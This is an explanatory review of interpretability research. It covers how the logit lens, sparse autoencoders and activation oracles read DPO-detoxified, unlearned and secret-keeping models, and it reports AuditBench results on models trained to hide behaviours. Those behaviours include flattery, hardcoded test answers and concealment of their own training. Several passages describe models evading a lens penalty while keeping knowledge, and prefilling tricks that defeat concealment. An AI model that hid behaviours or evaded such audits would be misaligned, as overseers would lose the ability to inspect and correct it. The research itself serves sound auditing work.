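The vector x is the residual stream, and GeLU passes large positive numbers through and turns negative ones into something close to zero. If x points along a neuron's key, the neuron activates strongly and adds a large multiple of its value vector to the stream. A value vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so we can also multiply it by the unembedding matrix to see which words the neuron promotes. Unlike an ordinary logit-lens reading, this needs no prompt, because it uses only the model's weights.

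GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, so it has 98,304 such neurons. To find the toxic ones, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream to separate toxic from harmless online comments, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One in layer 19 gave swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 gave "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". The seven neurons they list as examples all sit in layers 12 to 19, roughly the third quarter of the model. They searched every layer, so they did not choose this range beforehand, but a probe trained on the last layer may favour neurons that write in a late-layer format.

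These directions also affect the output. Subtracting the value vector of the layer-19 neuron from the last layer's residual stream lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305 and reduced fluency about as much as DPO did.

### The same word before and after training

The group compared the models layer by layer on 295 prompts after which the original GPT-2 predicted one particular swear word. They applied the logit lens at every layer and halfway through each layer, between attention and MLP. In the original model, the largest gains in the word's probability all came from MLPs. After DPO, the word's probability rose far less.

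In the trained model, the swear word mostly fails to build up, rather than passing through the middle layers at full strength and being dropped just before the output. Swear words are still readable in the weights. The value vectors that decoded to swear words before training still did so afterwards, and every block of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

Training had instead made those neurons activate less strongly. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to tiny weight changes in many earlier layers, which add up to a consistent offset in the residual stream and move it away from the toxic neurons' keys. Most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to this offset, but they still contribute to it because GeLU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. For example, if a value vector moves by −1 along some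 direction and its neuron has an activation of −0.05, the neuron's output moves by +0.05 along that direction. Thousands of nearly inactive neurons can together produce the offset this way without any of them changing much.

The group then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the trained model by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above the original model's level, with no loss of fluency, so the trained model can still produce toxic text through these neurons. This doesn't prove that DPO worked by making them less active, because a tenfold boost could overwhelm whatever else the training had changed.

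### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. Their team included Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study. They repeated the training, then took each original model, before DPO, and set the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxic direction to their average activations after DPO. They changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by quietening toxic neurons, this should produce most of its reduction in toxicity. The table gives average toxicity scores, from a different detector than the earlier study's.

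| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Counting only the neurons that a researcher would find by reading words, meaning those with a toxic word among their top ten, lowers the share to 20% in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other three. Of the four models, GPT-2, which the original study used, fits the original explanation best.

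The rest of the effect is spread across many neurons, each contributing a little. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, with a small net reduction. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative. Some value vectors that point away from toxicity give swear words only when their sign is flipped. DPO reduced toxicity partly by increasing the activation of such neurons, and someone who looks only at each neuron's top words would miss them.

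Patching all four groups reduces toxicity at least as much as DPO in two models and almost as much in the others. A large drop was likely, though, because the groups contain only neurons that moved in the helpful direction. A further experiment is more convincing because it uses nothing learned from the DPO-trained model. The researchers raised or lowered the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, depending on which way each neuron's value vector pointed. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models, but the models became somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

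Both studies found that the weight changes are tiny and widely distributed. The first study's explanation is that these changes steer the residual stream around a few toxic neurons, while the second's is that they add up directly to less toxicity. The patching results favour the second explanation. The reduction in toxicity was largest in the late layers, though Yang and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect their probe, which again came from the last layer.

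### Facts edited out of GPT-J

It is easier to test whether a model has lost a single fact than whether it has lost toxicity, which is diffuse. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) took about a thousand facts that GPT-J knew, all with one-token answers, and edited them out one at a time. They used ROME and a related method, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several MLPs instead of one. The standard edit makes the model give an empty response in place of the answer. The researchers then used the logit lens on intermediate layers to list 20 candidate words, and counted the fact as recoverable if the answer was among them.

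After ROME edits, the deleted answer was on the list of candidates in up to 38% of cases, and in 18% when the list held only one word. The highest rate for any combination of dataset and editing method was 89%, with MEMIT. Edits that taught the model a false answer sometimes hid the true one even less, and on one of the two datasets it was among the candidates 99% of the time.

Two features of the design push these numbers up. The researchers chose layers to recover as many answers as possible, which is reasonable when testing security but means the figures don't describe a typical layer. Also, a list of 20 words will sometimes include the right answer by luck, especially if the question asks for a country or a language, and the success rate counts those hits.

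The best defence added a second objective to the edit, flattening the lens's probabilities at intermediate layers so that no word stood out. With ROME, this cut the lens's success rate at recovering the facts from 38% to 2.4%. With MEMIT, the rate fell only from 73% to 39%. Even in the ROME-edited models, where the lens found almost nothing, rewording the question still drew out the answer in 28% of cases on one dataset and 19% on the other.

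### Unlearning in 2026

Researchers now usually call this task unlearning. In much of the recent work, they fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove some of those facts. Because the facts are invented, researchers can train a second model on everything except the facts to be removed, and measure how often the lens finds an answer that this model never learned.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, made this comparison for 398 publicly available models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. They used the Jacobian lens because unlearning may shift the residual stream into a format the plain logit lens can't read. They looked only at questions where the model no longer gave the author's name, and checked whether part of the name appeared among the lens's top ten words in a band of middle-to-late layers, which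 they had selected using other authors. In 85% of the models, it appeared more often than in the model never trained on the facts. On a scale where that model scores 0 and the original scores 1, the median was 0.69, so a typical unlearned model had moved less than a third of the way from the original to the model never trained on the facts. The medians for individual methods ranged from 0 to 1.

These leftovers help predict how quickly a model relearns what it was trained to forget. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on a few of the forgotten authors, knowledge of other forgotten authors also came back, and sooner in models with higher lens scores (a rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed). The score was a weaker guide to how many facts returned, with a correlation of 0.35, and only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual output test for forgetting.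 It barely predicted which facts would return, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. One possible reason is that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts and leaves the individual facts intact.

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), an older study, fits this idea. It restored the original activations and weights piece by piece in models unlearned with DPO and a second method. According to the summary in Lee, Kim and Jo's *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), the training had changed how strongly MLP neurons in the final layers activated but not their value vectors. This closely resembles what happened to the toxic neurons in GPT-2.

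The lens can also err in the other direction and make a fact look erased when it isn't. Lee, Kim and Jo measured erasure by copying residual stream vectors from the unlearned model into the original and checking whether the original could still produce the answer. In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens scored the fact as 80% erased overall and completely erased at the middle layers listed from 7 to 13. Patching gave an overall score of 21%. Evidently, the original model's later layers could still use vectors that the unembedding matrix could not decode into the answer. Despite such failures, the logit lens ranked second among 20 measures of forgetting across 150 unlearned models, behind the patching score.

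Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that this kind of gap is always possible. If the output step is insensitive to some direction in the final residual stream, a model can store any amount of information along that direction without affecting the output, much like the third coordinate in the three-word toy model. They also trained a separate decoder for each layer on some of the forgotten material and tested it on the rest. The decoders recovered substantial information from models that passed output tests. For one question about a year, three unlearned models gave wrong answers, but decoders at layer 28 of Llama 2 7B all produced the correct "2005". As with any probe, though, a decoder may recover information that the model no longer uses.

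If the fact is still in the model, the choice of layer matters when trying to remove it. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearning at several layers. Unlearning at layer 30 left the fact in place, and unlearning at layer 2 damaged the model's handling of other languages. Recall of the facts, as measured with the logit lens, dropped to nearly zero (1.5% in English) without such damage only at layers 9 and 16. Given the "historical fiction" example, a near-zero lens reading is weaker evidence of removal than it appears.

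Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, argue that no single layer is right for every fact. A model that had never seen the facts predicted 61% of the answer tokens. When they copied in the last position's vector from a model that had learned the facts, accuracy rose to 100%. Copying at the final layer would succeed trivially, so the useful measure is the earliest layer at which copying works, which varied widely between tokens. Their method therefore uses the logit lens to choose, for each token, the first layer from which the answer remains the top prediction. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a tenth of the authors to be forgotten, it scored 0.72 for similarity to a model that had never learned the facts, and the next best method scored 0.16. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.16, below a rival's 0.37.

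Song and colleagues added a penalty on the Jacobian lens score during training to reduce what the lens could find. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after further fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. The model had learned to evade the lens but kept the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report better results from training against decoders that keep adapting as the model changes. On a benchmark of news articles, their models recovered 19% less knowledge after renewed fine-tuning than models trained with a rival method designed to resist such fine-tuning. The two groups used different benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but a fixed lens does seem easy to evade.

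### Counting letters

A letter-counting task shows more clearly how an answer can be present early and lost late, though nobody tried to hide anything. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with the answer always 1, 2 or 3. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet a probe at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including when the model went on to answer wrongly. The probe did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

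The researchers then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, and tracked the gap in probability between the model's eventual answer and the correct one. The gap widened sharply at the end, where the final layer raised the probability of the model's wrong answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in LLaMA3.2-3B. In Qwen, the last two layers' MLPs and the final layer's attention all contributed to the widening, while in LLaMA it came almost entirely from the final MLP.

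Datta and colleagues call this suppression of the correct answer. The measure can't fully establish suppression, because the gap also widens when the wrong answer gains probability and the correct answer's probability stays the same. They chose prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the final gap had to be positive. Activation patching gave some independent support by identifying a late attention head in Qwen that consistently pushed against the correct answer, but they concede that patching isolated the effect less precisely than the lens did.

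Probes can also score well by using shortcuts. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) points out that a word with three of the same letter has to be fairly long, so a probe can do well by detecting length. In the paper's first counting test, probes beat a baseline built from such shortcuts in only 2 of 16 models. Controlling for length was not enough, because the letter asked about and the number of repeated letters still revealed much of the answer. When the test controlled for these as well, probes beat the baseline in 14 of 16 models, by up to 0.26. The models therefore do hold some information about the count, but a raw accuracy of 80% probably overstates how much.

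Base models and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern in their late layers, so it doesn't require special fine-tuning. If a word appears in a fine-tuned model's middle layers but not in its output, it may have been lost before the output in the original model too.

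## Models trained to keep a secret

A model trained to keep a secret is a cleaner test than one trained to forget a fact or suppress an insult, where it is hard to say how much should remain inside the model. The secret-keeping model has to use the secret to behave as trained but must never state it, and researchers know exactly what to look for.

### A word that never appears in the training data

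In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, based on the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, each with its own secret word. They chose common English nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, so the logit lens could show each word whole. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which reuses the models, lists "ship", "gold", "cloud" and "salt" among the words.

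A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the training conversations. Over three to five turns, the assistant gives hints while the user asks for more or guesses wrongly. The researchers checked that the secret word appeared nowhere in the conversations, so the model being trained has to infer it from what the hints have in common. If they mention wedding rings, alchemists and Olympic winners, a model that represents gold will predict the next hint better than one that doesn't.

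The same conversations probably also train the model to conceal the word. In a text full of hints about gold, "gold" would often be a natural next word, but it never appears, so training should lower its probability in the output. Training would then favour representing the word without producing it, a situation the logit lens seems well suited to studying.

When the researchers asked for the word directly, in various phrasings, the models never gave it. Prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to trick the models worked 2.4% of the time.

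### Is layer 32 in the middle?

Cywiński and colleagues applied the lens to every layer while the models wrote their hints. In their example, from the model whose secret word is "smile", the word's probability peaks at around layers 30 to 37, although the hint never contains it. The peaks often fell on common tokens such as an apostrophe, "a" or "the". The researchers chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there.

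Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so the peak lies between 71% and 88% depth, which fits the paper's phrase "middle-to-late layers". The group's next study calls layer 32 a middle layer, which is a loose description because it is at 76% depth. The location is not specific to secrets. In the largest Llama 2, English words dominated the lens's output from 51% to 88% depth on ordinary translation prompts, so late-middle layers may just be where a content word is easiest to read.

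The choice of layer 32 also relied on knowing the secret words. An auditor who didn't know them could not have seen that this layer shows them well, but could reuse the choice on a similar model.

To turn the readings into a guess, the researchers averaged each token's lens probability over the whole reply:

score(v) = (1/T) Σ lens_32,t(v)

Here v is a token, T is the number of tokens in the reply and the sum runs over its positions t. They then removed every token that appeared in the reply, since the reply never contains the secret, and guessed the remaining token with the highest score. Averaging makes the method automatic, but it gives low scores to words that are probable at only a few positions. A word with 60% probability at 2 of 30 positions and none elsewhere scores 4%, the same as a filler word with 4% at every position.

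### Sparse autoencoders

The study compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, applied to the same layer. An SAE is a small network trained to take a residual stream vector apart and rebuild it. In the simplest version it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where h is the original vector and ĥ the rebuilt one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry, called a feature, for each column of W_dec, and that column is the direction the feature adds when it is active. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while penalising active features, so the network learns to describe each vector with only a few of them.

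The SAE in this study comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma 2. It has about 16,000 features for a residual stream of 3,584 numbers. Each feature can specialise because there are so many and so few are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

In the three-word toy model, an SAE might rebuild the state (1.5, 0.5, 4) as 0.5 × (3, 1, 0) + 4 × (0, 0, 1). The first feature points towards "gold" and the second along the third coordinate, which the logit lens can't display. But an SAE needs training, and it has no feature for anything that was rare or absent in its training texts.

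Cywiński and colleagues selected the features with the highest average activation over a reply and translated them into words with a lookup table. In the "smile" model, feature 9936, which corresponds to smiling, was strongly active on many tokens of a reply that never mentioned a smile.

### The hints give more away than the layers

The researchers tried each method ten times on each model, using a different prompt each time. Their main measure is the share of the 20 models for which at least one attempt succeeded, because they reasoned that an auditor could check a short list of candidates by hand.

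| Method | At least one success in ten | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
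| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The logit lens found the secret word in 7 of 20 models with one guess per prompt and in 15 (75%) with five. Five guesses on each of ten prompts can produce up to 50 candidates, so the 75% counts models where the word appeared anywhere on a fairly long list. The most frequent guess across the ten prompts was right for only a quarter of the models.

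Gemma 3 12B, which saw only the hints, named the word for 19 of the 20 models with a single guess per prompt. Cywiński and colleagues play this down because a model that conceals an objective wouldn't give clues about it. That prediction is reasonable, but the result also casts doubt on the lens readings. These are averaged over the hint's tokens, and by the middle of a sentence about alchemists and wedding rings, any competent model might have "gold" in its late layers, with or without a secret. Excluding the words of the hint does not remove this effect. The study has no comparison with the original Gemma, so it can't distinguish a secret learned in fine-tuning from a word inferred from the hint.

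### Three kinds of secret

Five months later, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, added that comparison and two more kinds of secret. They retrained the Taboo models with the words "gold", "moon" and "cloud". In another pair of models, one acts on the belief that the user is a woman and the other on the belief that the user is a man. The last model follows an instruction hidden in the prompt.

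| Secret | Original model | Examples that teach the secret | Examples that teach concealment | Layer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 | 32 of 42 (76% depth) |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 | 23 of 42 (55%) |
| An encoded instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 | 50 of 80 (63%) |

The gender models learned from first-person questions whose best answer depends on the user's sex. When the user asks how much iron they need each day, one set of training answers recommends 18 mg, the figure for most women under 50, and the other recommends 8 mg. No answer says outright that the user is a man or a woman, and when the user asks for their gender, the training answer is a refusal.

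The third model receives an ordinary question and an instruction encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, in which "gold" becomes "Z29sZA==". The model must follow the instruction without revealing it. For example, if the instruction is to answer like a telegram, the model writes an answer full of "STOP". This secret is in the prompt, unlike the word and the gender, which exist only in the weights.

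All the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that require the secret, they scored far above the original models and about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt.

The training data also contained ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn of secret-related material. As Karvonen, Chua and colleagues explain in *Activation Oracles* (2025), this dilution addresses the concern that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable patterns in a model's activations. The May study describes no unrelated chat in its training data, so its results may overstate how well the lens works.

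The group picked the two Gemma layers by trying them out, and used layer 50 for Llama because it was the only layer with a public sparse autoencoder. Llama's 63% depth is therefore not evidence of where the instruction is easiest to read.

### An auditor with a list of words

The October study gave the readings to another language model, the auditor, and measured whether its guesses improved, rather than scoring the readings directly. The auditor was always smaller than the model it examined (Gemma 3 4B for the Gemma models), because people may one day have to check systems more capable than any auditor they trust. For the encoded instruction, the auditor was Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64 and so couldn't read the answer directly.

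In each trial, the auditor received one prompt, one reply and, depending on the condition, a list of words or features from inside the model. For the Taboo models, the list contained the logit lens's top 100 tokens. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each of the five guesses was to the true instruction, and the score is the best rating, shown here out of 100.

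The group also tried a close relative of the logit lens, embedding similarity. It compares the residual stream vector with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, by the angle between them, and skips both the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. These are the results on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint or a question about posture:

| What the auditor saw | Word | Gender | Instruction |
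|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1% | 51.8% | 23.7 |
| + logit lens | 84.0% | 68.2% | 18.5 |
| + embedding similarity | 85.1% | 55.7% | 48.8 |
| + SAE feature descriptions | 62.4% | 85.4% | 19.9 |
| + logit lens on the original model | 19.4% | 51.5% | 13.3 |
| + embedding similarity on the original model | 29.9% | 49.3% | 27.4 |

For the secret word, the lens doubled the auditor's success rate, while applying it to the original Gemma instead cut the rate by more than half. The auditor's instructions said that the listed tokens "often represent the exact secret word itself", so a list of irrelevant words led it away from guesses it might have made from the hint. Across all three secrets, readings from the original models gave almost no help, except slightly with the secret instruction, because the original Llama can already decode some Base64.

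The control addresses the doubt about the May study, and so does a change in where the group read the vectors. For the Taboo models, they read them at the two markers that open the model's reply, before the model has written its hint, so the hint could not have influenced the readings. When the lens shows "gold" at these markers and the prompt is only "Clue me in", the word must have come from fine-tuning.

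The doubled success rate still depends on a weak auditor, since a stronger one would have had less to gain from the lens. In May, Gemma 3 12B guessed the word from a single hint 54.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the 4B model here. The comparison is rough because the words and the models differ.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for the secret word by comparing each fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. It takes 500 transcripts of the hint game for each of 21 Taboo models, reads layer 32 at the same opening markers, and divides the activations into regions. To exclude what the original model would also represent, it keeps only the regions that the fine-tuned model's activations fall into and the original's never do on the same transcripts. It then ranks the vocabulary by similarity to each region's average. The secret word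 came first for at least one region in 12 of the 21 models, and was among the top four in 17. The selection uses no knowledge of the word, but a model can have several such regions, so an auditor would still have to choose between them.

### Gender and the encoded instruction

The lens did less well on the other two secrets, for different reasons. Because gender isn't a single word, the lens on the gender models showed a mix of names, translations and gendered nouns at the pronouns in a user's question. The highest-ranked words matched the trained gender, but words for the other gender appeared further down, and some of them probably misled the auditor. Natural-language descriptions of SAE features raised the auditor's success to 85.4%, well above its success with the lens. For the Taboo models, actual words helped more than descriptions, as one would expect when the secret is a word.

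To choose which features to show the auditor, the group multiplied each feature's average activation by log(1/d), where d is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature active on 1% of text counts 6.6 times as much as one with the same average activation that is active on half of it. This lowers the ranking of features for punctuation or the start of a sentence, which are strongly active in all kinds of text.

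For the encoded instruction, the auditor did slightly worse with the lens than with no reading, while embedding similarity doubled its score. The lens shows which token the model would predict next, whereas embedding similarity shows which input token the vector currently resembles. The model apparently decodes a Base64 string piece by piece as it processes it. At the fragment that completes the code for "demonstrate", for instance, that word stood out clearly by embedding similarity. There is no reason to expect the lens to show the word there, because the next token will be another fragment of code.

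Gemma, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, while Llama 3.3 uses two separate ones. This may be why the two methods gave nearly identical results for the secret word but not for the instruction. An auditor who used only the logit lens on Llama would have concluded that layer 50 contained little trace of the instruction.

### When the model simply refuses

The group repeated the test with prompts that demand the secret outright, such as a fake debugging command or an announcement that the game is over. Here the auditor could also use methods that need no access to the model's layers:

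| What the auditor saw | Word | Gender | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4 |
| + logit lens | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4 |
| + best other internal reading | 2.9% | 87.0% | 52.2 |
| + continuation of a prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9 |
| + message written in the user's place | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8 |

On the secret word, the auditor's success with the lens fell from 84% to 4%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without drawing on its secret. It must represent gold to give a hint about gold, but it can refuse with a stock sentence that would be the same for "moon" or "cloud", and the 150 refusals in the training data taught it such sentences. The lens then shows the word in only a fraction of the replies. Cywiński and colleagues print an example in which "gold" tops the lens's list during a refusal, with "sorry" and "apologies" below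 it, but they say they picked it for clarity.

The lens's result for gender fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%. Those readings come from the pronouns in the user's question, such as "my", where the model's representation of the user doesn't depend much on whether it will later refuse.

So the logit lens can reveal a secret only on a prompt that makes the model use it. An auditor who doesn't know what the secret is for will have trouble choosing such a prompt. With Taboo the choice is easy, because the auditor knows that the model plays a guessing game.

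### Is the secret absent or just unreadable?

A reading of 4% doesn't prove that the word is absent from the vectors. Karvonen and colleagues tested the same three families with a reader of a different kind. An activation oracle is a copy of the original model that researchers train to answer questions about vectors. They add a vector v to the oracle's own residual stream h at a placeholder token, after its second layer, scaled to match:

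h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. The oracle then answers a plain question, such as what the secret word is. It is trained on about a million examples, such as stating the sentiment of a text or predicting neighbouring words from the vectors alone, and none of the vectors come from a fine-tuned model. Without this training, the method is called a patchscope.

On direct requests for the secret, the oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. The comparison is not exact because the oracle received vectors from the whole prompt while the lens used two positions, and Karvonen and colleagues averaged over 20 Taboo models instead of three. Still, the secret could be read from the model's vectors on some prompts where the lens found nothing.

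Karvonen and colleagues took their vectors from 50% depth, well before the layers where the lens first showed the word. Usable information about the word is therefore present halfway through the model, and the lens shows the word late partly because it only later takes the form of an output token.

### Why prefilling failed on the secret word

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. In a variant, researchers have the model write the user's next message, on the theory that training taught it to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. For the gender and the encoded instruction, these two methods had success rates above 95%, higher than any internal method.

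Some of this success comes from selection, because the group tried ten opening phrases for each secret on separate prompts and kept the best. For gender, the phrases scored between 45% and 88%. For the instruction, all ten scored at least 98%, but a phrase like "This secret side constraint decodes to:" largely prompts Llama to do something it could already do.

Prefilling succeeded only 4% of the time on the secret word. The "gold" model seldom refused, but it completed the sentence with a wrong word, often "secret". The researchers then noticed that it occasionally gave the right word in a foreign language. Neither prefilling nor asking for the word in another language worked alone, but combining them succeeded very often.

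Cywiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning suppressed the English token "gold" but left the concept intact. That would fit the lens's readings, which list "gold" alongside its Turkish, Portuguese and Chinese equivalents. It would also fit Wendler and colleagues' proposal that Llama 2 represents concepts that are close to English words but distinct from them. If this is right, the concealment consists of two learned behaviours: a refusal at the start of the reply, which prefilling bypasses, and a penalty on one token at the end, which changing the language avoids.

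*Diff Mining* (2026) finds the same gap in the model's output. It compares the final logits of a fine-tuned model and its original, and lists the tokens whose logits training raised most often. For the "smile" model, the list includes "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", each prominent at more than 40% of positions, but not "smile". Training had lowered the logit of "smile" while raising those of related words. An investigator could guess the topic from this list without looking at any inner layer.

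### Does changing the model change the secret?

Cywiński and colleagues also tried to disrupt the concealment by adding random noise to the residual stream at one layer. They tested several layers and noise levels and kept the best combination. The auditor's success rate barely rose on the secret word, from 1.1% to 1.4%, and went from 50% to 57% on gender. They attribute these small gains mainly to clues revealed in less coherent replies.

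*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) intervenes on the "gold" model in a more targeted way. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns from two models at once, so it can pick out features that matter in only one of them. The method found two features specific to the fine-tuned model. Steering with one of them on unrelated questions, such as what is worth paying attention to, made the model cautious and inclined to refuse. Steering with the other made it talk in riddles and hints, as if playing a guessing game. Subtracting the features removed both effects.

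Neither feature made the model say "gold", although the texts that most activated the riddle feature were full of clues about gold. So there is causal evidence for the game and for the caution, but a ranked list of words would hardly have revealed the directions involved. None of these studies has shown that removing the word "gold" at layer 32 stops the model from giving good hints.

### AuditBench

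The logit lens ranks words, so a secret word is an easy target for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the lens on more worrying secrets. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some hardcode the answers to programming tests they can't otherwise pass.

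The group made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching concealment. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Before any concealment training, the models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark. To teach concealment, the group collected confessions from a version of Claude instructed to play a model with the same hidden behaviour. Another language model rewrote these confessions so that they no longer revealed the behaviour, and the group trained the 56 models on the rewritten replies. In the tougher version, called KTO, training also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

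The auditor is an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can hold conversations with the model, test hypotheses about it and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses at the behaviour. The group ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had another language model write a large batch of varied prompts, then returned all the answers at once:

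| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batch of raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batch of messages written in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batch of prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. Taken together, the five tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type, which learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. On models with the tougher concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

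The lens tool's design explains some of this. It reads layer 50 of 80 on 50 generic prompts and keeps only the positions where the reading differs from the final output by a KL divergence of more than 12. The rationale is that a hidden thought must differ from the model's output. But a large divergence also occurs wherever the lens can't decode a layer, so the filter may keep noise along with secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the threshold by trying 15 values on 12 of the models, but kept the layer fixed.

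The targets are a bigger obstacle, because no token means "gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers". A model also need not represent this habit on a generic prompt, just as a Taboo model need not represent "gold" during a refusal. None of the internal tools helped the agent find the habit. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could have the model write the user's messages, because the model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

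Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the agent didn't use it. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. On the model that resists AI regulation, with document training and the milder concealment, features about AI governance did lead the agent toward the right answer. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 without the tool. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with a batch of prefilled replies, which requires no access to the model's layers.

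## Comparing thirty-three models before and after narrow fine-tuning

Most of what the logit lens shows in a fine-tuned model was already there before fine-tuning. An investigator who also has the original model can subtract its activations from the fine-tuned model's to isolate the change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models, each fine-tuned on narrow material. They ran the models on unrelated web text, and in most cases the differences in the middle layer still pointed to the fine-tuning material.

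### Subtracting one model from the other

The activation difference at layer ℓ and position j is

δ_(ℓ,j) = h_(ℓ,j)(fine-tuned) − h_(ℓ,j)(original)

where both models read the same text. The group took 10,000 texts, kept the first five tokens of each, and averaged the differences separately for each position. This gave five vectors per model, all from the middle layer.

Averaging removes most of what depends on the individual text, so the method finds constant shifts. A change that occurs only in texts about cooking adds little to an average over 10,000 mixed texts, while a change that occurs in every text remains in full. The activations change more on text from the training topic. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the activations of Taboo models shifted roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the word-guessing game as on neutral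 prompts.

The three-word toy model shows why subtraction helps. Suppose the original model's middle-layer vector averages (0.5, 2, 1) over ordinary text and the fine-tuned model's averages (0.8, 2, 1). The logit of "gold" rises from 1 to 1.6 after fine-tuning, but the logit of "the" is 4 in both models, so the lens ranks "the" first for both vectors. Subtracting the original vector from the fine-tuned one gives (0.3, 0, 0). The lens ranks "gold" first for this difference, with logits of 0.6 for "gold", 0.3 for "silver" and 0 for "the".

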